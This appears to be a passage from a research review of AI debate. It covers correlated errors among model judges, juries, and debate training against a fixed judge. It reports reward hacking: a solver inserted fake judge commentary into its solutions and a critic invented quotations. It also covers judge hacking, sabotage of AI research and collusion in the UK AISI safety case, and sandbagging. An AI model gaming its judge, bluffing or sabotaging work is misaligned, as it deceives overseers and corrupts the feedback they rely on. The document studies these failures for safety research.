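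The closest test of accuracy comes from marking mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions to which an AI judge had given a badly wrong mark, and rewrote them in a standard format without changing their logic. The judge was still badly wrong on 64 of them and exactly right on only two, so presentation was not the main difficulty for these solutions. Some of the small improvement might have come from marking them again, since the researchers had picked solutions on which the judge did badly.

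Tone may not be the main difficulty in debates either. Cai and colleagues found that an explanation's level of rhetoric did not predict how much it misled judges that could see the image in question. When human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates chose the wrong answer, the most common cause was the truthful side's poor choice of quotations, and the researchers did not list tone among the causes. They might have missed an effect of style that the judges themselves didn't notice, and strict word limits had already removed most differences in length. Still, neutral prose would not have supplied better quotations. Even the gain from showing the judge only quotations can't be credited to removing style alone, because this also removed the debaters' unsupported claims.

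## Panels of judges and whether their errors are independent

One judge's biases matter less if several judges vote and the others don't share them. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.343+0.441=0.784.$$

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, and nine such judges would reach 90%. The three-judge panel stays at 70% if its members always err on the same questions.

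A panel of three judges does best when their errors never overlap, which is better than independence, and worst when exactly two judges err on the same question, which is worse than all three making identical errors. If the judges make 90 errors in total on 100 questions, and each error falls on a different question, the majority is always right. If the errors fall in pairs, the majority is wrong on 45 questions and right only 55% of the time. Majority voting also lowers accuracy when the judges are independent and usually wrong. Three such judges who are each right 40% of the time are right only 35% of the time as a panel.

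### Nine models, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much model judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 items and no debaters, and the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people on each item.

If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the panel is worth about

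$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or about 2.2 votes. As the panel grows, the formula approaches $1/\bar\phi$, which is about 2.6. More judges of the same kind would therefore never be worth three votes.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items. A simulation of judges with the same individual weaknesses but independent errors predicted about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. The panel still beat the judges' average of 67.5%, but the best judge scored 71.8% and clearly beat the panel on two other datasets. Kohli's more elaborate ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation, even with access to the answer key.

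Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so the models may sometimes have sided with a large human minority. That can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

### Beliefs recorded before the debate

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested single judges and panels on debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it only funded exploratory research and gave up. Before the debate, judges said what they believed about the topic in general and which of the two statements they thought was true.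 They then read three rounds of argument and chose again. The study collected 507 judgments from humans and more than 75,000 from models.

Recording judges' beliefs before a debate shows how many judges the debate corrects and how many it misleads. The researchers balanced the sample so that roughly half the people in most conditions began with a false general belief.

| Single human judges | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to the truth | Switched away from it |
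|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant ($p=0.028$). Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, but it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did. The direct comparison is weaker than it looks in the table, because the debate group started 10 points lower and chance could easily produce a 9-point difference in final accuracy between groups this small. The switches are better evidence for debate, because nearly five times as many people moved toward the truth as away from it.

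Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests the benefit may carry over, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

Results for single model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, largely because of reading order. It was right 67.7% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. Such judges on a panel would all make this error if they read the debate in the same order.

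The larger models already knew most of the answers, so Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Under these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 50.3% to 60.1% and left Claude Sonnet 4's almost unchanged.

### Human panels

Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The groups' simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both improvements were significant ($p=0.028$).

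These figures compare panels before and after a debate, so most of the improvement comes from individuals changing their minds and less from voting. In the three experiments that supplied the panel members, 58.6% of individual verdicts after the debate were right. If three judges were each right that often and their errors were independent, their majority verdict would be right 62.8% of the time, close to the panels' 62.5%. But with only 72 panels, the 62.5% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so members' errors may still have overlapped considerably.

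The panels' accuracy depended heavily on what their members believed before the debate. In half the panels, most members started with the true general belief, and the weighted vote after the debate was right 86.1% of the time. In the other half, most started with the false one, and the vote was right only 44.4% of the time, even though the debate had helped these panels a lot.

Weighting votes by confidence makes sense for people because their confidence was somewhat informative. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts in that analysis. But the weighted vote was right on only two more panels out of 72 than the simple majority.

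Discussing a debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy in judging it. In one experiment, small groups read a debate and then talked for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. When a person instead discussed the debate with two models, one assigned to each side, human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

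### Model panels

The model panels included either copies of Claude Sonnet 4 or a mix of five models from three companies. Carro and colleagues told some members to hold the true general belief and others the false one. The table gives the accuracy of the group's decision for voting and forced agreement, and the accuracy of individual members for open discussion.

| Panel of three | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
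|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Copies, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Copies, open discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Copies, forced to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Different models, open discussion | 59.8% | 59.5% | 63.1% |

None of the methods significantly improved the models' accuracy overall, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. The design made it hard for voting to help, because half the panels had a majority instructed to believe something false. After the debate, those panels voted correctly 12.1% of the time, compared with 95.5% for panels where the majority held the true belief. The experiment confirms that a vote can't correct an error that most of the panel shares, but it doesn't measure how often models share errors without being instructed to.

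The confidence scores used in weighted voting also gave little indication of which verdicts were right. A model was about 10 points more confident when its verdict matched the belief in its instructions, but only 3.5 points more confident when its verdict was right.

The discussions also showed who gives way. The next table covers judges who disagreed with the majority of their panel after the debate.

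| Panel | Right judges who gave up the right answer | Wrong judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Among copies of the same model, judges who were right gave way more often than judges who were wrong, even though the right judges were more confident on average. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive in such panels, which would count against the 2018 claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. They also note that models may have adhered more firmly to the false beliefs in their instructions. In the three-judge panels, the difference between right and wrong judges was not statistically significant. Among different models the pattern reversed, and the reversal was significant for panels of seven.

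The debate lowered the accuracy of those diverse seven-judge panels from 61.3% to 58.3%, and discussion then raised it to 64.3%. The benefit may not come from using different models, because the judges also had different personas, such as "a lifelong Democrat" or "an Atheist person". Carro and colleagues didn't test a vote among different models without discussion, the case where the arithmetic of independent errors would apply most directly.

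### Three copies reading the same documents

In Ji's panel, the skeptic, the advocate and the domain expert were all copies of GPT-5.5. They judged whether documents supported a claim, first separately and then after reading one another's arguments. A fixed rule combined their verdicts. The test covered 1,950 claims from six benchmarks, with every possible speaking order.

The panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points higher than a single judge's to 4.4 points lower. It was reliably better on two benchmarks, reliably worse on one and not clearly different on three. The single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of discussion. When another model was the single judge, the panel scored 1.3 points lower than it on the benchmark where the panel had gained most.

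Ji used a program to measure how far each second-round argument differed in meaning from what the panel had already written. The median difference was 0.068, where 0 means no difference, so the typical second-round argument added very little. The advocate's errors correlated with the domain expert's at 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the benchmark. Applying Kohli's formula to all three pairs of roles shows that the panel is equivalent to about 1.1 to 1.4 independent votes.

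The skeptic was more independent on some benchmarks, and on one its errors correlated at only 0.29 with the advocate's. But the rule accepted any two matching verdicts before applying the skeptic's veto, so the two most similar judges could always outvote the most distinctive one.

Rewriting the skeptic's instructions raised accuracy on 120 test claims from 53.3% to 59.2%, but the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of rewrites tried. All seven additional correct answers came on claims the panel had previously declined to decide. The new instructions made the panel more willing to give a verdict on the same evidence.

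### Agreement after one round

A split vote is useful even when the majority is wrong, because the people running the panel can use it to decide which cases to check. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how quickly discussion removes this signal. Seven models from seven companies judged whether 600 programs were correct, first separately and then over three rounds in which each saw the others' verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. A program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, which the judges never saw.

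For the 291 programs with readable verdicts from every judge in every round, the results were as follows.

| | Separate verdicts | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Majority verdict correct | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

Before discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds of discussion, the majority was wrong about 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. In the first round, 96.3% of the judges who changed their verdict moved toward the majority they had seen. One judge that had correctly found a bug switched to the majority's verdict, writing "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

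The title of Shu's paper refers to a series of control tests on 280 programs. These tests changed what the judges saw before they gave their second verdict.

| What the judges saw | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First verdict, nothing from others | 43.2% |
| A request to look again, nothing from others | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with generic reasons | 78.2% |
| The others' real verdicts, no reasons | 89.6% |
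| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Most of the agreement appeared when judges looked again without hearing from the others. Reading the other judges' reasons along with their verdicts raised agreement only 4.3 points more than reading the verdicts alone. Agreement after a discussion is therefore poor evidence that the arguments were good.

The 291 programs were easier than average. Shu had to drop a program whenever a judge's response was unreadable, and this happened much more often on contested programs. One model caused most of these failures, but the same pattern appeared without it. A smaller test on mathematics problems gave similar results.

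Shu then replaced one judge's vote with an outside check, which ran each program on a fifth of the tests. With seven judges, changing one vote can change the result only if the vote is 4 to 3. Before discussion, the check corrected the verdict on two programs if it replaced a judge on the majority side. After one round of discussion, it changed no verdicts, whichever judge it replaced.

Counting the check as one vote among seven undervalues it, though. A program that fails a single test is wrong even if all seven judges approve it. Passing a fifth of the tests proves much less, and when Shu let the check overrule the panel after discussion, whether to accept or reject a program, only one in three changes was right. A better rule would reject any program that fails a test and treat a pass as weak evidence. Shu recommends running the check before any discussion or second look, while the split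 votes still show where errors are likely.

### When discussion can beat a vote

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, explain why discussion so often adds little. If participants only mix their answers and nothing favours the correct one, the expected share of correct answers stays the same. Discussion can beat a vote if the majority is wrong but someone has the right answer and the group can recognise it.

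Let $H$ be the share of questions on which someone has the right answer but the majority is wrong, $M$ the share on which nobody has it, and $V$ the share on which the majority is right. If discussion corrects a fraction $R$ of the first group and $I$ of the second, and spoils a fraction $L$ of the third, its gain over voting is

$$G=HR+MI-VL.$$

Suppose $H=20\%$, $M=10\%$ and $V=70\%$. If discussion corrects 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, it gains 9 percentage points. If it also spoils 5% of the third group, it loses 3.5 points, for a net gain of 5.5. In Shu's experiment, $H$ was 16 out of 291, or 5.5%, and discussion corrected only two verdicts. By the third round $H$ was zero, because no judge still held the right answer on any program that the panel got wrong.

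A panel can recover a right answer from a minority of its judges only if the evidence outweighs the difference in votes. Zhao and colleagues model this by adding weight to each answer for the evidence that supports it. Suppose two judges think Ines is avoiding a tax and one thinks she is hiding her brother. If neither answer was favoured at the start, the evidence for the brother must outweigh the evidence for the tax by more than one vote. A quoted line in which she speaks to him in the hold should be worth far more than that, but a panel that only counts votes would ignore it.

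The experiments had small models answer questions together rather than judge a debate. With one of these models, ordinary discussion averaged 74.8% across eight tests, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 separate answers, so discussion sometimes does better than voting.

### Juries against a debater that looks for errors

Calculations about voting assume that the questions are fixed, but debaters can steer toward claims that a judge gets wrong. As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposes "debate-by-jury", with several human judges, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) develop the idea as a defence against judge hacking, and Carro and colleagues set out to test their paper.

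Suppose each judge is wrong about 10% of the claims a debater could steer toward. Against a single judge, the debater can use any of these. Against three judges whose errors are independent, the debater needs a claim that fools at least two of them, and only 2.8% of claims do. Against nine, it needs to fool at least five, and fewer than 0.1% of claims do. But if all the judges are wrong about the same claims, the figure stays at 10% however large the panel is.

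The debater needs only one claim that fools the jury, so even a very small share of such claims may be enough. If it could choose from 10,000 claims, about nine would fool a majority of the nine independent jurors. Voudouris points out that shared biases can also make a jury worse than a single judge. If a claim misleads each juror 60% of the time, it misleads a majority of three 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73% of the time.

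The experiments give this proposal partial support. Carro and colleagues' human panels did about as well as independent judges would have, but they were usually wrong when most members started with the same misconception. Kohli found about two effective votes among seven companies' models, so choosing models from different companies is not enough to make a diverse jury. By the same measure, human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, which favours human jurors, though they cost more and work more slowly. The results also suggest that jurors should vote before they talk, at least if they are copies of one model.

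None of these experiments tested a jury against a debater that was looking for the jury's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements, so their results describe typical questions. The researchers acknowledge that the defence has to hold for the worst claims a debater can reach. A jury that does well on average may still have a few blind spots that its members share, and training could lead a debater to exploit them.

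A developer could look for such blind spots by giving prospective jurors questions with known answers and choosing people or models that rarely get the same questions wrong. Varying what the jurors see may help too. Half could read the debate in the opposite order, which would stop a bias toward the first speaker from pushing every vote the same way. Ji suggests giving panel members different documents or tools. In the Ines case, three jurors who read the same few quotations may all fail to notice that a scene is missing. If each could ask its own questions of a fact-checker that has the whole story, one might find the scene, and the others could then check the line themselves.

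## Training debaters against a fixed judge

A judge can do well in every test and still fail once its verdicts become training rewards. Training changes the debaters but not the judge, so whatever wins the judge's approval becomes more common, including arguments that win only because the judge makes a mistake.

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of wrong solutions to mathematics problems if they contain the phrase "by a well-known result", and 5% if they don't. If a model uses the phrase in 1 of every 100 wrong solutions, the judge accepts about 5.6% of its wrong solutions. A test on 200 wrong solutions would include about two with the phrase, so the testers would probably miss the weakness. But training rewards the solutions the judge accepts, so the model learns to use the phrase more often. Once the phrase is in 90% of the model's wrong solutions, the unchanged judge accepts 54.5% of them.

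This is judge hacking. Picking the best of 16 drafts, as Khan and colleagues did, puts less pressure on the judge than training does, because it can only select arguments the model already writes. Training can make a rare habit routine. In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind suggest that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent the judge, unless something in the process prevents it. A critic might prevent it, since the critic gains by telling the judge that the result is not well known.

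### One training step

The paper itself, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, appeared in August 2026. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the rewards. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. (Both are old models by now.) The same model played solver and critic under different instructions, and a training step went as follows:

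1. The solver reasons privately, then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the visible solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times, each time from scratch.
4. The solver's reward $r$ is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is $1-r$. If six verdicts favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
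5. A program deducts points from a critique that exceeds the word limit.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded responses more likely.

The algorithm picks one turn at random, keeps the earlier turns fixed and samples several versions of the chosen turn to learn which work better. It updates the model only on those versions. About half of each batch therefore trains the model to solve problems, and the rest trains it to criticise solutions.

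Averaging eight verdicts reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes all eight times. The researchers used the answer key to measure progress, but not to compute these rewards. In a separate run, they used it to reward the solver directly, which showed roughly how well training could go with perfect verdicts.

### With and without a critic

The solver started out slightly worse at the problems than the judge, which solved about two thirds of them, but soon overtook it. When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell.

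The solver had learned to write the judge's verdict into its own solution. By the 30% mark in training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic, and by the 60% mark almost all did. It also took shortcuts, used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

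One problem was about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many different orders could the remaining letters be typed? The solver reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, which gives $2^7=128$ possibilities, and that letter 9 would always come next. Its solution included lines such as "Bob can't find flaws", although there was no critic, called Bob in the experiment, in this version of the training. The judge retraced the argument and accepted it. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it partway through the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, so the answer is

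$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

A critic could have explained this in two sentences. When training included a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the same hacking habits. Its accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
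| Answer key | 77.3% |

The researchers measure the benefit as the share of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key that the critic closed:

$$\frac{0.7474-0.7263}{0.7730-0.7263}=\frac{0.0211}{0.0467}\approx 45\%.$$

This percentage is less precise than it looks because it is one small difference divided by another. The answer-key figure comes from a single run, and its 95% interval starts at 75.9%. Using either end of that interval would change the percentage to about 66% or 34%. The researchers also calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but concede that this is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

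The steadier accuracy matters more than the 2-point difference. A developer needs an answer key to tell when accuracy peaks, and a developer who had one could train on it directly. Without a key, the developer sees only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall. A solver trained without a critic may therefore end up well below 72.6%. Training with a critic should leave the solver close to its best accuracy whenever training stops.

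Some of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so it had less chance to find the judge's weaknesses. Training a solver alone at the same slow rate would show how much this matters. However, slower training doesn't easily explain the higher peak. The debaters also seemed to have stopped improving against each other by about 40% of the way through training, which suggests that the solver wasn't just at an earlier stage of the same decline.

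Tricks for fooling a judge also seem to carry over between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The solver trained on the answer key earned much higher rewards on its training problems than on new ones, but the gap was small for the solver rewarded by the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar errors across problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could corrupt the solver's behaviour on many others.

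### A measure of the judge

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts match the answer key. Suppose the judge accepts $a$ correct answers and rejects $b$, and accepts $c$ wrong answers and rejects $d$. Then

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The following invented judges each assess 75 correct and 25 wrong answers.

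| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 15 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Hacked by the solver | 74 | 2 | 76% | 0.17 |
| Hacked by the critic | 15 | 24 | 39% | 0.19 |

Like macro-F1, the MCC is low when the judge accepts nearly everything, as in the second row. It also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject nearly everything, so it can reveal hacking by either side. In the experiment, the MCC declined steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

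### The critic hacks the judge

The critic did not have this effect in the researchers' first attempts. With no limit on length, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to side with whoever wrote more. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, because if the critic wins every time, a correct solution gets no more reward than a wrong one and the solver has nothing to learn from.

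The researchers then limited the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, leaving the critic's private reasoning and the solver's solution unrestricted. Training was stable under all three limits and reached similar peaks. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy held up.

The limit left enough room for some good objections. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression, and its answer required a cubic equation to have three positive roots. The solver had checked a condition that is necessary for three real roots but doesn't guarantee them. The critic pointed out in about 70 words that the equation has only one real root at the solver's chosen value, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

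Outside competition mathematics, an honest critic may need more words than the limit allows. Showing that a long proof fails may require reconstructing several steps, and showing that an experiment is misleading may require explaining what a proper control would have found. The researchers acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining subtle errors. The similar results at 50 and 150 words suggest that this did little harm in competition mathematics, where a critic can often refute a solution by pointing to one wrong step, but they are weak evidence about research proposals. Although a word limit blocks the exploit that the researchers had noticed, a critic can still bluff in 50 words, and the judge's bias remains.

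Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One set of instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and required it to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it got no reward for conceding. Many of its objections were to steps the solver really had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Rewards also overrode the solver's instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, it gradually learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems correctly.

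The blog post argues that a dishonest critic is acceptable because developers would deploy only the solver's first answer, discard the rest of the debate, and want that answer to survive the strongest attack available. But the solver and critic are the same model, so training may reward it for bluffing in half of each batch. The post warns that rewarding a model for circumventing its task could make it more willing to misbehave elsewhere, and the same concern seems to apply to the critic's training. The experiment measured accuracy in mathematics, which wouldn't reveal such a change.

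Elasky and colleagues found that untrained critics help only when they evaluate answers more accurately than the judge does. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a critic on the answer key, and it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic may have had trouble convincing the judge even when it could identify the correct solution, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change.

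A weaker judge made the hacking worse. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. The critic then invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. Letting the solver rebut the critic made the judge more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to the level it reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttals were full of capitals and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. With the normal judge, a rebuttal didn't help, which fits the results from untrained debates.

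### Better answers from a worse judge

A concurrent experiment with a similar design had a more worrying result. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable.

The solver's answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, because the solver learns from the difference between its rewards for correct and wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so that being right raises the solver's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. If the critic's bluffs lower these acceptance rates to 40% and 10%, the judge rejects most correct answers, but being right still raises the solver's chance of winning by 30 points. The solver keeps improving until the critic wins so often that the difference almost disappears,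 as presumably happened when critiques had no word limit.

The concurrent experiment used easier problems, most of which its model could already solve before training, and capped the model's reasoning at 768 tokens. The Google DeepMind researchers think the cap was a response to the easy problems. They used harder problems and more capable models, and they trained all of the model's parameters. These differences may matter less than the word limit they put on their critic, since it had also hacked the judge before they restricted it. Carro and colleagues conclude from this work that stopping debaters from exploiting the judge remains an open problem.

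### Training with checked quotations

The judge had no outside evidence in either of these mathematics experiments. The Google DeepMind judge's instructions ruled out code, search and calculators for everyone, so it had to work through each objection on its own. A short program could have listed the possible orders for the secretary's letters and shown that the answer was wrong.

In an earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to debate QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. A program marked each quotation as valid or invalid, which gave the judge some checked evidence. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first trained on human verdicts because the original model was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

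At each turn, one debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward for a speech was the judge's final confidence in that debater's side, averaged over the debates that followed from it. Training then made the model more likely to produce the speech with the higher reward. After two rounds of training, the model beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. On 433 new questions, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the trained debaters than with the starting version, a small but clearly significant gain. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, but they did not make the judge more accurate.

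The trained debaters quoted 96% more words in their speeches, while the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeat themselves. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. Apparently the consultants had learned tricks specific to the training judge, while the debaters' methods persuaded both judges. Comparing win rates across two judges is a useful test for judge hacking because it needs no answer key, though it would miss weaknesses that the judges share.

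Replies to the opponent don't seem to explain the gain, since judges were just as accurate after a single turn, when neither debater had seen the other's argument. Arnesen and colleagues think that showing the judge both cases together discourages tricks during training, because an unsupported claim looks weak beside a quotation. Checked quotations probably made that contrast clearer, but the study had no run without them for comparison. The debaters were also much smaller than the judge and were trained only briefly, so the judge faced a much easier test than in the mathematics experiments. Because the debaters were assigned their answers, the study could show whether the judge became more accurate, but not whether a model learned to give better answers of its own.

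Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models in prover-estimator debate on QuALITY. The estimator could read the passage, and the rewards depended on whether GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0 judged subclaims to be true. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed from its starting version. The main runs used a model with only 1 billion parameters, its subclaims often had little to do with the original question, and the judgments of those subclaims were noisy. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what this kind of training can learn, but results from models this weak don't show whether stronger ones would fail too.

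### What a safety case needs from the judge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. In this safety case, debate training is supposed to make the system honest, and it continues during deployment to keep the system honest.

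The judge in this plan is a model that imitates human judgment, since people couldn't rule on every debate. UK AISI expects the judge's random errors to cancel out over training but requires limits on two kinds of systematic error. People must not be consistently wrong about too many of the small claims that debates end in, and the model must not consistently mispredict what people would say. Trial debates in fields with known answers could provide evidence about people's errors, but the results might not carry over to fields where the answers are unknown. Nobody yet knows how low the error has to be. The plan also fails if the judge model deliberately misrepresents human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging.

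The plan also needs evidence that the debaters have not held back strategies that would have earned high rewards. This requirement makes the judge's reliability even more important, because a debater that explores every rewarding strategy will also find the ones that fool the judge. UK AISI notes that thorough exploration helps only if the rewards are sound.

Before anyone uses a finished research paper, a version of the system debates it several times, and the paper must pass every time. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, it would pass five in a row about once in 100,000 attempts. But a false paper that exploits an error the judge makes every time would pass all five. Replacing the judge with a jury would help only if the jurors didn't share the error.

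The stable MCC in the Google DeepMind experiment is relevant to this part of the safety case because it measures the judge's performance on arguments already shaped by training. But the experiment used mathematics problems with short critiques, and compared the judge's verdicts with an answer key. UK AISI expects good human judgment to be among the hardest requirements to meet, and suggests better tools for judges and rules that let debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased. UK AISI does not consider the overall argument strong with the techniques available in 2025.
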